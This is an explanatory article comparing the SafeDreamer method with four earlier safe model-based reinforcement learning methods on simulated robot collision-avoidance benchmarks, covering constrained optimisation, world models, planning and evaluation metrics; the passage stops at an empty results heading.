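# Weidong Huang's SafeDreamer compared with other safe model-based reinforcement learning methods

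## Safe reinforcement learning with a learned model: the problem and how it is measured

SafeDreamer is a reinforcement learning method for training simulated robots to carry out a task without running into things. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. After each action it receives a reward, a number that measures progress on its task, and over many attempts it shifts toward actions that bring more reward. SafeDreamer does much of this practice in a learned model of the environment and counts unsafe events separately. In *SafeDreamer*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) report almost no unsafe events by the end of training, even when the agent sees only camera images.

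Weidong Huang, the first author, was at Beihang University's School of Cyber Science and Technology and did the work while visiting Peking University. Jiaming Ji, Borong Zhang and Yaodong Yang were at Peking University, and Chunhe Xia was at Beihang. Huang and colleagues presented SafeDreamer at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2024.

Huang also co-authored two papers whose tools the team used to test SafeDreamer. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) released the benchmark, and *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) released a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms. The team took five model-free baselines, which learn only from real interaction with the environment, from OmniSafe. For the competing methods that learn a model, it ran separately published code. One group therefore wrote the method, the benchmark and some of the baseline code. This is not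 unusual in a small field, but it gives later retests by outsiders more weight.

### Reward, cost and the constrained problem

Safe reinforcement learning tracks a cost separately from the reward. In the benchmarks discussed here, the cost is usually 1 at a step where something unsafe happens, such as the robot touching an obstacle, and 0 otherwise. A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe event, but Ray, Achiam and Amodei identify two problems with this in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. First, nobody can know before training which penalty will give the desired level of safety. A penalty that is too small produces a reckless agent, while one that is too large may keep the agent from learning anything. Second, a fixed penalty ignores the need to stay safe during training.

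Their preferred alternative is the constrained Markov decision process, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, a cost function and a limit $b$ on cost. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The problem is to find the policy that solves

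$$\max_{\pi} J^R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J^C(\pi) \le b,$$

$$J^R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad J^C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big].$$

Here $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all possible random outcomes. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes later steps count for less. Benchmark scores are the undiscounted totals of reward and of cost over an episode, which lasts 1,000 steps in these tests. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit, but Ray and colleagues combine them into one, as do Huang and colleagues.

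When the problem is small and its probabilities are known, linear programming solves it exactly. A robot with a camera has far too many possible states for that, so practical methods settle for approximations. The most common starting point is the Lagrangian method, which turns the constrained problem into one without a constraint by adding an adjustable weight on cost, the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$:

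$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J^R(\pi) - \lambda \big(J^C(\pi) - b\big).$$

If a policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and increasing $\lambda$ lowers the whole expression without bound. If the policy stays within the limit, the minimum is the reward alone, reached at $\lambda = 0$ (or at any $\lambda$ if the bracket is zero). Maximizing over policies therefore selects the safe policy with the highest reward.

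In practice training alternates between improving the policy at the current $\lambda$ and adjusting $\lambda$ to the cost just observed:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J^C - b)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. Suppose the multiplier is 0.5, the step size 0.01 and the limit 25. An episode with a cost of 40 overshoots by 15, so the multiplier rises by 0.15 to 0.65. If the next episode costs 15, it undershoots by 10 and the multiplier falls to 0.55. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret the multiplier as a price. At 0.65, the agent does well to give up as much as 0.65 of reward to avoid one unit of cost.

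This price trails behind the agent's behavior, since it moves only after the costs have come in. The formula also has an abrupt edge, because the ideal multiplier jumps from zero to infinity as a policy crosses the limit. As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, smooth that edge with the augmented Lagrangian, which keeps each new multiplier close to the last. Write $\Delta = J^C - b$ for the overshoot and $\mu$ for a penalty weight that never decreases during training. The amount subtracted from the reward is then

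$$\Psi = \begin{cases} \lambda \Delta + \frac{\mu}{2}\Delta^2 & \text{if } \lambda + \mu\Delta \ge 0,\\[2pt] -\frac{\lambda^2}{2\mu} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and the multiplier becomes $\lambda + \mu\Delta$, or zero if that is negative. With the numbers above and $\mu = 0.01$, an overshoot of 15 gives a penalty of 7.5 from the ordinary term and 1.125 from the squared one. The slope matters more than the total. One further unit of cost now adds 0.65 to the penalty, which is exactly the value the multiplier is about to take, so the policy faces the new price at once instead of one update later. Far enough below the limit the penalty goes flat, and only the reward drives learning. LAMBDA, the method that As and colleagues introduced, uses this form, and so does one variant of SafeDreamer.

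### Learning from imagined experience

A model-free agent learns to avoid collisions by experiencing them. Ray and colleagues trained each of their simpler robots for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes, and their four-legged robot for 100 million steps. They point out that model-free algorithms that don't store past experience must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. In a simulator this takes only computing time, but on a physical robot it would break equipment or injure people.

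A model-based agent needs fewer such encounters. It acts, stores what happened, and fits a network that predicts the next state, the reward and the cost of an action. It uses those predictions to choose or improve its behavior, then returns to the real environment for more data. An imagined collision harms nobody, and the agent can revisit one real collision in many imagined variations. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, tried this on simulated robot navigation. They report sample efficiency several orders of magnitude better than constrained model-free methods, and far fewer constraint violations than the best existing methods.

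The drawback of using a learned model is model error, the difference between what the model predicts and what the environment does. An agent that searches for plans with high predicted reward and low predicted cost tends to select plans whose reward the model overestimates or whose cost it underestimates. If the model drops an obstacle from its predictions, for example, a path through that obstacle appears fast and free of cost, so the agent chooses it. Yarden As and colleagues warn that such inaccuracies can mislead an agent into unsafe actions, and they address this by estimating the model's uncertainty. Huang and colleagues blame inaccurate modeling of safety for the failure of earlier model-based methods to get close to zero cost.

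When the input is a camera image, an encoder first compresses the observations and actions so far into a latent state, a compact set of numbers. The model then predicts the next latent state from the current one and the chosen action, usually without generating future images. Researchers call the encoder and predictor together a world model. The latent state has to include whatever matters for safety, even things the camera no longer shows, because a robot that turns can still run into a hazard that has left its view. Huang and colleagues made this easier by giving the agent both a forward and a rear view.

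Predictions also get worse the further ahead they run, so agents imagine only short stretches, such as 15 steps at a time in SafeDreamer. To account for what comes after, an agent can learn a critic, a network that estimates the total future reward or cost from a given state. An agent with a cost critic can rate a plan that ends just in front of an obstacle as worse than one that ends in open space, even if neither touches anything within the 15 steps. As and colleagues found that short-range planning without critics led to shortsighted behavior. But cost critics also make errors, because unsafe events are rare in the data, which makes their long-run total hard to learn.

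An agent can use a world model for online or background planning. In online planning, it searches over imagined action sequences every time it must act. This lets it respond to the current situation, such as a moving obstacle, but it is slow. In background planning, the agent trains a policy on imagined sequences between episodes. It can then act with a single pass through a network, which is fast enough for real-time control, but the policy must have learned in advance what to do. SafeDreamer has variants of both kinds.

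### Searching for a safe plan

For online planning SafeDreamer uses the constrained cross-entropy method. In the original version, by Wen and Topcu, in *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the algorithm draws whole policies at random, tries each one out and needs no model. Planning with a world model applies the same idea to short sequences of actions:

1. For each of the next 15 steps, start with a bell curve over possible actions, described by a mean and a standard deviation.
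2. Draw several hundred action sequences from these curves (SafeDreamer draws 500) and run each through the world model to predict its reward and cost.
3. Keep the sequences whose predicted cost is under the limit and rank them by predicted reward. If too few pass, rank all the sequences by cost instead, lowest first.
4. Take the best of the ranking and reset the means and standard deviations to match them.
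5. Repeat from the second step, six times in all in SafeDreamer's case. Then draw one sequence from the final curves, carry out only its first action, and plan afresh at the next decision.

Suppose a hazard lies between the robot and its goal. Most sequences in the first round may run through it. The ranking then favors those that touch it least, so the next round of samples moves away from it. Once enough sequences avoid the hazard, the ranking switches to reward, and the search looks for the quickest way around. The search puts safety first throughout and doesn't need a safe plan to start from. With these settings, each decision takes 45,000 imagined steps (500 sequences of 15 steps, over six rounds), which is why online planning is slow.

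Wen and Topcu also prove that their method converges under certain conditions. Their proof concerns many rounds of sampling policies and testing them on the actual system, so it does not apply to six rounds inside a learned model, where a sequence counts as safe based only on the model's predictions.

### The tasks and the scores

The benchmark goes back to OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite in which simulated robots must complete a task in a cluttered arena. The robots are Point, which turns and drives on a flat plane; Car, which steers with two independently powered wheels; and the four-legged Doggo. The layout changes randomly each episode, so an agent cannot memorize a safe route. Each of the three tasks has two difficulty levels with costs.

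| Task | What earns reward | What incurs cost at level 1 | What incurs cost at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reaching a series of marked positions | Entering hazards, which are danger zones on the floor | More hazards, and touching or moving fragile vases |
| Button | Pressing whichever button is highlighted | Hazards, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins | More hazards and gremlins |
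| Push | Moving a box to a series of positions | Hazards | More hazards, and fixed pillars |

In each task the agent also earns small rewards for getting closer to its target. Safety Gym depended on software that lost support after 2021. Safety-Gymnasium, its 2023 successor, runs directly on the current physics engine and adds robots and more realistic scenery for agents that learn from images. Each test is named for its robot, task and level. For example, SafetyPointGoal1 is the Point robot on the Goal task at level 1.

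Ray and colleagues proposed the scores that Huang and colleagues also report. The reward return is the total reward of an episode and the cost return is its total cost, both averaged over test episodes after training. The cost rate is the total cost of the whole training run divided by its number of steps. The two returns need to be read together, since a robot that never moves usually has zero cost but achieves nothing. Ray and colleagues found a steep trade-off between reward and cost. On a scale where an ordinary algorithm that ignores cost scores 1.0, its Lagrangian version reduced cost in excess of the limit to 0.026 but also reduced reward to 0.24. They rank any agent that breaks the limit below any agent that keeps it.

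The usual cost limit is 25 per episode, or one unsafe step in 40. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) still use it in *CRAX*, a newer and faster benchmark. They tested seven model-free algorithms and concluded that learning safe policies from images remains largely unsolved. Huang and colleagues set a much stricter limit of 2. The cost counts unsafe steps but doesn't measure their severity, so a cost of 25 could mean 25 brief touches or one slow drive across a danger zone.

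An agent whose final policy is safe may have been quite unsafe while it was learning. The cost return cannot show this because it comes from tests after training. The cost rate can, but only as an average over the whole run. Suppose that in a run of 1,000 episodes, the first 200 each incur a cost of 100 and the rest incur none. The cost rate is 0.02, below the 0.025 that corresponds to a limit of 25, even though the agent spent 200 episodes at four times the limit. Ray and colleagues concede that a long run can average away a bad start, and that a run with large swings can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

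The limit has a similar weakness. It applies to average cost, so it does not guarantee that any single episode is safe. Nine episodes with zero cost and one with a cost of 20 average out to 2, which meets even the strict limit. Small test samples make this worse. Huang and colleagues average over 10 episodes per evaluation, and a policy that fails badly in one episode out of 50 would show no such failure in about 82% of those evaluations.

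Kushwaha and colleagues describe stricter definitions of safety: limits that must hold at every step, limits on the probability of ever failing, and limits on the average cost of the worst few percent of cases. A limit at every step is closest to what most people would want from a robot working near them, but it is much harder to learn, and engineers often enforce it with a separate filter that blocks unsafe actions. Average cost remains the most common choice in research, and Huang and colleagues use it for SafeDreamer.

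## Four earlier methods: CAP, LAMBDA, Safe SLAC and MBPPO-Lagrangian

Four model-based methods that appeared between December 2021 and October 2022 also define safety as a limit on average cost. SafeDreamer later used them as baselines. Each learns a model of the environment and has to stop the agent from exploiting the model's errors.

### CAP: a surcharge for uncertainty

*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) introduces CAP, which guards against model error by adding a penalty to the predicted cost wherever the model is uncertain.

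They first work out how large the surcharge has to be. Write $u(s,a)$ for an upper bound on the model's error after action $a$ in state $s$. The error is the largest gap between the true and the predicted probability of any set of next states, so it lies between 0 and 1. Write $V_{\max}$ for the largest discounted cost that could still follow from any state. Then

$$J^C(\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat T}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(c_t + \gamma V_{\max}\, u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big],$$

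where the average runs over sequences imagined with the learned model $\hat T$. The proof replaces predicted next states with true ones, one step at a time. Each replacement changes the expected future cost by at most $V_{\max}$ times the error, and the factor $\gamma$ appears because that cost starts one step later. If the surcharged cost is within the limit in the model, the true cost is within the limit in the environment.

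Even a small error raises the cost a lot. With a cost of at most 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, $V_{\max}$ is 100. An error of 0.01 then adds 0.99 to the cost of that step, almost as much as a collision that is sure to happen.

To apply the bound, Ma and colleagues need a $u$ that they can compute without knowing the true environment. They have one for tabular problems, in which the states and actions form a finite list:

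$$u(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{|S|}{8\,n(s,a)} \ln \frac{4K|S||A|}{\delta}}.$$

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $n(s,a)$ counts how often the agent has tried action $a$ in state $s$, and $K$ is the number of training rounds. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy that meets the surcharged limit during training is safe. This proof doesn't extend to a robot with continuous positions. Such a robot has infinitely many states and almost never returns to exactly the same one, so the counts carry no information. CAP's exact solution method also fails there, because it is a linear program with one variable for every state-action pair.

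Even on small problems, the penalty used in the proof can be so large that no policy satisfies the limit. Ma and colleagues' test problem has 64 squares and four moves, and training lasts 30 rounds of 500 steps. If those steps were spread evenly, each pair of square and move would be visited about 59 times by the end of training. For a 95% guarantee, the formula then gives a $u$ of about 1.35, which is more than the largest possible error.

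In practice, therefore, they use $\kappa/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$ as the surcharge and adjust the weight $\kappa$ after each episode, using the real cost $J^C$ that the agent has just incurred:

$$\kappa \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \kappa + \alpha\,(J^C - b)\big).$$

This update has the same form as that of a Lagrange multiplier, but a higher $\kappa$ increases only the penalty on uncertainty, whereas a higher multiplier increases the penalty on all cost. If the model is wrong where its estimated uncertainty is low, a higher $\kappa$ helps little.

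In a gridworld with random rewards and costs, CAP produced no unsafe policy in any of 100 runs. With $\kappa$ fixed at zero, which removes the penalty, the same method produced about 10 unsafe policies out of 30 per run and earned almost the same return (0.50 against CAP's 0.49). Nonzero fixed values of $\kappa$ did worse than the adaptive one on both safety and return. Ma and colleagues take the result as confirmation of their theory, but they tested the adaptive penalty, for which they have no proof. In their appendix, they also suggest that the return was unusually high in the first round because the early policy may have broken the cost limit, which is hard to reconcile with a count of zero unsafe policies.

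For larger problems, CAP plans online with the constrained cross-entropy method and estimates uncertainty from an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same task. When the input is a state vector of quantities such as joint angles and speeds, the uncertainty penalty is the largest spread that any of five networks predicts. When the input is an image, the penalty is the disagreement among five networks that each predict the next latent state.

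Ma and colleagues tested the first version on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose cost is its speed. After 100,000 steps, CAP had a return of 1,456 and a cost of 144 against a limit of 152, and had broken the limit in fewer than two of 100 episodes on average. PPO-Lagrangian, the Lagrangian version of a standard model-free algorithm, took 1 million steps to reach a similar return of 1,437 and broke the limit in 108 episodes. However, the task is an easy test of safety because speed both earns the reward and incurs the cost, so the agent only has to run just below a speed limit.

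Car-Racing, which CAP learned from images, was harder. The cost counts steps on which a wheel skids, and the limit is zero. After 200,000 steps CAP had a return of 21.7 and a cost of 0.4, but 93 of its 200 training episodes had included a skid. Fixing $\kappa$ at 1 reduced that to 30 episodes, but the car barely drove and its return was 6.2. Each run took about 10 hours on one graphics card. Ma and colleagues did not test CAP on Safety Gym, so these scores are of little use for comparing it with the other three methods.

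### LAMBDA: the highest estimates from five models

CAP's penalty depends on a single uncertainty value at each step. LAMBDA, which As and colleagues developed at ETH Zurich, instead simulates outcomes under several different models. It learns a world model from camera images and keeps a probability distribution over the model's weights, estimated from their average and spread during training. This takes less computation and memory than training several separate world models.

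To improve the policy, LAMBDA draws five sets of weights from the distribution. Each gives a slightly different world model, and LAMBDA runs the same policy in all five for 15 steps from the same starting state. Critics supply the reward and cost beyond those steps. LAMBDA then keeps the highest of the five reward estimates and, separately, the highest of the five cost estimates:

$$\max_{\pi} \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} J^R(\pi, p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{p' \in \mathcal{P}} J^C(\pi, p') \le b,$$

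where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of plausible models. Suppose four models put the cost of a policy near 12 and the fifth puts it at 30. The average is under 16, well within a limit of 25, but LAMBDA trains on the 30 and pushes the policy toward caution. The high reward estimate works in the opposite direction. It draws the agent toward behavior that might pay off, so that caution about cost does not stop exploration altogether.

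This protects the agent only if the true environment resembles at least one of the plausible models, which As and colleagues assume. They compared their design with a version that averages the five models. The averaging version generally earned less reward and was less safe, and it failed to learn PointButton1.

LAMBDA was tested on six Safety Gym tasks, with 1 million training steps on PointGoal1, PointGoal2 and CarGoal1 and 2 million on the other three.

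| Task | Reward return | Cost return (limit 25) | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 18.8 | 11.2 | 0.034 |
| PointGoal2 | 13.3 | 9.1 | 0.043 |
| CarGoal1 | 16.7 | 23.1 | 0.036 |
| PointButton1 | 5.4 | 21.7 | 0.038 |
| PointPush1 | 0.3 | 21.4 | 0.017 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 5.9 | 11.4 | 0.046 |

LAMBDA was the only method in the comparison whose final policy met the cost limit on all six tasks. It also had the highest average reward, 1.53 times that of PPO, which ignores cost. But that average is high largely because of DoggoGoal1, where LAMBDA scored 5.4 times as much as PPO and every other safe method had a negative score. On the other five tasks, LAMBDA averaged 0.75 times PPO's reward, about twice the 0.38 of TRPO-Lagrangian, a model-free method that slightly exceeded the limit on two of them.

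The safety constraint also reduced LAMBDA's reward only slightly on several tasks. When As and colleagues removed the cost term from training, the agent earned no more reward on PointGoal1, CarGoal1 or PointButton1. So the steep trade-off between safety and reward that Ray and colleagues found for model-free methods is not a fixed property of these tasks.

LAMBDA's clear failure was PointPush1, where a return of 0.3 means that the robot hardly moved the box toward its target. The version without a cost term also failed. As and colleagues suspected that the box was hiding the target from the camera while the robot pushed. When they made the box partly transparent, LAMBDA solved the task safely. The model-free methods did not have this problem because they used a simulated distance sensor that detects targets through objects.

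LAMBDA was also unsafe during training. Its cost rate was above 0.025, which corresponds to the cost limit of 25, on every task except PointPush1. Its short training still kept down the total number of unsafe steps. On PointGoal1 it took about 34,000 unsafe steps in 1 million, while TRPO-Lagrangian had a somewhat lower rate but took roughly 285,000 in 10 million.

As and colleagues named safety during learning as an open question, and the same group addressed it in two later papers. In *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization*, As, Krause and Sukhija (2024) added obstacles to three Safety Gym tasks and found that LAMBDA needed roughly 1.5 million steps to get under the limit. Their new method, CERL, uses better uncertainty estimates and an optimizer designed to keep each new policy some distance from the limit. It stayed under the limit throughout training,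 but ended with slightly less reward than LAMBDA on the Goal task.

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) went further and proved that an idealized algorithm stays safe while learning, provided that it starts with a policy known to be safe and that the environment is smooth enough to model. Unlike LAMBDA, ActSafe begins with a deliberate exploration stage. It tries policies that are already estimated to be safe but whose outcomes it predicts poorly, because the data may show that other, better policies are safe too.

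LAMBDA's other drawback was computing time. One million steps took about 18 hours on a single graphics card. A physical Point robot would take only about half an hour to run the same number of steps, so nearly all the time went into training the networks.

### Safe SLAC: a latent state without imagined futures

Safe SLAC avoids errors in imagined sequences in the simplest way, by not generating any. Hogewind and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* as an extension of the stochastic latent actor-critic, an earlier image-based method. Safe SLAC trains a latent model to predict rewards and safety violations, so the latent state has to retain information relevant to both. It then uses the model only to turn camera images into latent states, and the policy and critics learn from experience in the real environment.

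Safe SLAC does not train its agent on imagined steps, so errors cannot build up over 15 of them, and the method needs no estimate of the model's uncertainty. The latent state itself can still be wrong, for example by missing a hazard. The agent also can learn about collisions only from real ones, because it cannot practice them in imagination.

Hogewind and colleagues also changed how the Lagrange multiplier is updated. LAMBDA adjusts its multiplier using the cost that its model and critic predict. If those predictions are too low, the multiplier stays too low, and the policy can keep exceeding the cost limit. Safe SLAC uses the costs of real episodes instead, because the safety critic's estimates are biased. CAP likewise sets $\kappa$ from real costs.

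Safe SLAC failed on PointPush1, as LAMBDA had. The two methods use a latent model in quite different ways, so their shared failure fits As and colleagues' explanation that the difficulty lies in what the camera can see.

### MBPPO-Lagrangian: many models and a tighter limit

*Model-based Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via a Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithm* (Jayant and Bhatnagar, 2022) introduced MBPPO-Lagrangian, which returned to imagined experience but used state vectors instead of images. It runs PPO-Lagrangian inside a learned model. PPO improves a policy in small steps by limiting how far each update can change the probabilities of its actions.

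The model is an ensemble of eight networks, each predicting an average next state and a spread around it. Imagined sequences last 80 steps. At each step, the method picks one of the networks at random to make the prediction, so a policy gains little from a mistake that only one network makes.

After each round of updates, a second check decides whether training inside the current model should continue. Jayant and Bhatnagar take the six networks with the lowest error on held-out data and run the old and the new policy in each. They call the share of networks in which the new policy earns more reward the performance ratio:

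$$\text{PR} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,J^R_i(\pi_{\text{new}}) > J^R_i(\pi_{\text{old}})\,\big],$$

where $n$ is 6 and $J^R_i$ is the reward return that network $i$ predicts. Training continues while the ratio is above 66%, which requires at least four of the six. Otherwise the agent goes back to the real environment, collects new data and retrains the networks. So updates stop when the networks are evenly split, and also when they all agree that the policy has stopped improving. The check looks only at reward. An update that raises reward in every network passes even if the networks disagree sharply about its cost.

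For cost, the method relies on a stricter limit. An episode in these tests lasts 750 steps, but an imagined sequence covers only 80 of them, so its cost comes out far below that of a full episode. Scaling the limit of 18 by 80/750 gives 1.9. Jayant and Bhatnagar found that agents trained with this limit still broke the real one, which they attribute to model error. They therefore multiply the limit by a smaller factor $\beta$:

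$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J^C - \beta b)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $\hat J^C$ is the predicted cost. (The paper prints a minus sign before $\eta$, which would lower the multiplier when cost is too high and looks like a slip.) With their choice of $\beta = 0.02$, the limit on an imagined sequence is 0.36, about a fifth of the scaled value. A smaller $\beta$ makes the agent safer but reduces its reward. Unlike CAP's $\kappa$, $\beta$ stays fixed throughout training, so someone has to find a good value for each new problem by trial and error.

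Jayant and Bhatnagar tested the method on the Goal task with the Point and Car robots, using eight runs of 450,000 steps each. With both robots, the final policy met the limit of 18 and earned about as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian did after roughly 2 million steps. They estimated that the method needed three to four times fewer samples and took about 60% fewer unsafe steps. MBPPO-Lagrangian also earned more reward than safe-LOOP, a model-based method that plans online, with a similar number of unsafe steps.

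These results are not directly comparable with LAMBDA's or Safe SLAC's. Jayant and Bhatnagar's published code removes the vases from the arena, raises the number of hazards from 10 to 15 and shortens the episodes. They also changed the state vector to make the environment easier to model. Their agent receives information about hazards directly, while LAMBDA and Safe SLAC have to extract it from images. In a master's thesis on the same method, Jayant (2022) examined which parts of the state vector influence each action and concluded that the agent can deal with hazards as long as the vector describes them.

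MBPPO-Lagrangian used fewer samples than PPO-Lagrangian but took much longer to train. Its 450,000 training steps took about six hours, most of it spent on learning the model, whereas PPO-Lagrangian converged in 14 minutes. Safe-LOOP needed 51 hours. In a simulator, where steps are fast, PPO-Lagrangian therefore reaches the same result sooner, and MBPPO-Lagrangian is worth using only where real steps are slow or dangerous.

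MBPPO-Lagrangian failed on DoggoGoal1, with a return of −0.69 against 1.63 for PPO-Lagrangian and 21.3 for PPO without a cost limit. Jayant and Bhatnagar point out that a cautious agent sees less of its environment, so its model has less varied data to learn from. This difficulty affects any safe method with a learned model. They also found that the model's error on the Goal task fell more slowly under a cost limit.

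The four designs differ mainly in how they use the model and in whether real or predicted costs steer the training.

| Method | Input | Use of the model | Protection against model error | What it adjusts to meet the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAP | State vectors or images | Online planning | Surcharge on cost where the model is uncertain | Weight of the surcharge, from real costs |
| LAMBDA | Images | Training a policy on 15-step imagined sequences | Highest cost estimate from five sampled models | Lagrange multiplier, from predicted costs |
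| Safe SLAC | Images | Representing the current state | No imagined sequences | Lagrange multiplier, from real costs |
| MBPPO-Lagrangian | State vectors | Training a policy on 80-step imagined sequences | Eight networks, a check on reward and a tighter cost limit | Lagrange multiplier, from predicted costs |

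## SafeDreamer: how it works and how it scored against the others

SafeDreamer reuses several ideas from these four methods. Two of its variants plan online with the constrained cross-entropy method, as CAP does, and the third trains a policy on imagined sequences with LAMBDA's augmented Lagrangian. SafeDreamer doesn't estimate the model's uncertainty, so it has no equivalent of CAP's penalty or LAMBDA's five sampled models. Huang and colleagues rely instead on a more accurate world model and two separate estimates of cost.

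### A world model that also predicts cost

SafeDreamer extends DreamerV3, a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm that Danijar Hafner and colleagues released in 2023. At each step, an encoder turns a 64-by-64-pixel image into a set of discrete codes. A recurrent network adds a memory of earlier steps, and the codes and memory together form the latent state. The recurrent network also predicts the next codes before the next image arrives.

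Other networks, called decoders, reconstruct the image and the reward from the latent state. Huang and colleagues added one for the cost. At each step, the model's training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}} - \ln p(o_t \mid s_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid s_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid s_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the latent state, $o_t$ the image, $r_t$ the reward and $c_t$ the cost. The first term penalizes the gap between the codes that the network predicted and those that the encoder then produced. The last term is the addition, and it pushes the latent state to retain whatever helps predict unsafe events.

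Huang and colleagues also added a cost critic, which works like DreamerV3's reward critic. Both learn their targets on a compressed scale, $\text{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1)$, on which 100 becomes 4.6 and −100 becomes −4.6. This lets the same settings handle tasks whose rewards and costs differ greatly in size. LAMBDA builds on DreamerV1, the original 2019 version, which doesn't compress its targets this way. Huang and colleagues see that as one of LAMBDA's weaknesses.

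To estimate long-run cost, SafeDreamer blends the costs that the model predicts with the critic's forecasts:

$$\hat C_t = \hat c_t + \gamma\big((1-\rho)\,V^C(s_{t+1}) + \rho\,\hat C_{t+1}\big), \qquad \hat C_H = V^C(s_H).$$

Here $\hat c_t$ is the predicted cost of step $t$, $V^C$ is the cost critic, $H$ is the last imagined step and $\gamma$ is 0.997. The estimate would add up the predicted costs and use the critic only at the end if the weight $\rho$ were 1, and would rely on the critic after a single step if $\rho$ were 0. Huang and colleagues use 0.95, which is close to the first case. They estimate long-run reward in the same way.

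### Three variants

OSRP (online safety-reward planning) follows the constrained cross-entropy method, but in each round it adds 25 action sequences from a policy trained to earn reward without regard to cost. These sequences keep the search from becoming too conservative. They also raise the number of imagined steps per decision from 45,000 to 47,250.

OSRP measures a plan's safety only by the costs the model predicts within the next 15 steps. Huang and colleagues left the cost critic out of this test to avoid the critic's errors. As a result, OSRP can miss a danger just beyond the fifteenth step.

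OSRP-Lag uses the critic again. It applies the same safety test, then ranks the plans that pass by $\hat R - \lambda \hat C$, the estimated long-run reward minus the estimated long-run cost times a Lagrange multiplier. A plan that leads up to an obstacle can therefore pass the test and still rank low.

The multiplier follows a rule that Adam Stooke and colleagues developed in 2020, the PID Lagrangian. It responds to three quantities from real episodes:

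$$\lambda = \max(0,\; K_P P + K_I I + K_D D).$$

$P$ is the latest overshoot of the cost limit, $I$ is the running total of overshoots, and $D$ is the rise in cost since the previous episode, or zero if cost fell. Huang and colleagues set the three weights to 0.01, 0.1 and 0.01. Suppose the limit is 2, the total starts at zero and two episodes cost 3 and then 4. After the second episode, $P$ is 2, $I$ is 3 and $D$ is 1, so the multiplier is 0.33. Nearly all of that comes from the running total, while the last term reacts early when cost starts to climb. (The paper's pseudocode adds $D$ to the running total instead of $P$. The total could then never fall, so this looks like a slip.)

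Huang and colleagues cap the multiplier at 0.75. Even at the cap, a plan with one more unit of long-run cost than another ranks higher if it brings over 0.75 more units of reward. The safety test therefore has to exclude plans that are dangerous in the short run.

BSRP-Lag, the background version, trains its policy on 15-step imagined sequences, with $\hat C$ as the cost in the augmented Lagrangian. It compares the limit with a discounted cost forecast from each imagined state, so a limit of 2 is not quite the same constraint for BSRP-Lag as for the online variants.

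| Variant | How it chooses an action | Cost estimate | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSRP | Search at every decision | Predicted costs over 15 steps | None |
| OSRP-Lag | Search at every decision | Predicted costs for the test, cost critic for the ranking | Set from real episodes |
| BSRP-Lag | Trained policy | Predicted costs and cost critic together | Set from imagined sequences |

### The safety test, and why the limit is 2

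The cost limit applies to a whole episode, but a plan covers only 15 steps. Both online variants therefore scale the plan's predicted cost up to the length of an episode before they compare it with the limit $b$:

$$\frac{L}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} \hat c_t < b,$$

where $L$ is the episode length and $H$ is 15. (The full formula also discounts later costs, which changes little over so few steps.) With a limit of 2 and 1,000 steps per episode, a plan passes only if its total predicted cost is under $2 \times 15/1000 = 0.03$. Since an unsafe step costs 1, the predicted cost works roughly like a probability. A 4% chance of touching a hazard for a single step is enough to reject a plan.

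The threshold also depends on whether $L$, which Huang and colleagues define only as the episode length, counts simulator steps or decisions. SafeDreamer repeats each action for four simulator steps, so an episode of 1,000 steps contains 250 decisions. If $L$ counts decisions, the threshold is $2 \times 15/250 = 0.12$. A plan that the model predicts will end in a collision has a predicted cost near 1, so it fails under either count.

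SafeDreamer aims for zero cost, but its planner needs a cost limit above zero because the network rarely predicts a cost of exactly zero, even in an empty arena. If it predicts a false cost of 0.0005 per step, that adds up to 0.0075 over 15 steps, which scales to 0.5 per episode. The plan passes at a limit of 2, but at a limit of zero it fails, as does every other plan. The search then always picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost and never ranks plans by reward, so nothing steers the robot toward its goal.

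This fits what Huang and colleagues observed. At a limit of 1 or below, both online variants struggled to converge in the available training time. BSRP-Lag, which has no such test, worked with a limit of zero on some tasks but took much longer to train. Huang and colleagues settled on a limit of 2 for all three. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), which introduces the later method SPOWL, treats such fixed thresholds as a limitation and uses a cost critic to adjust them.

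### The main results

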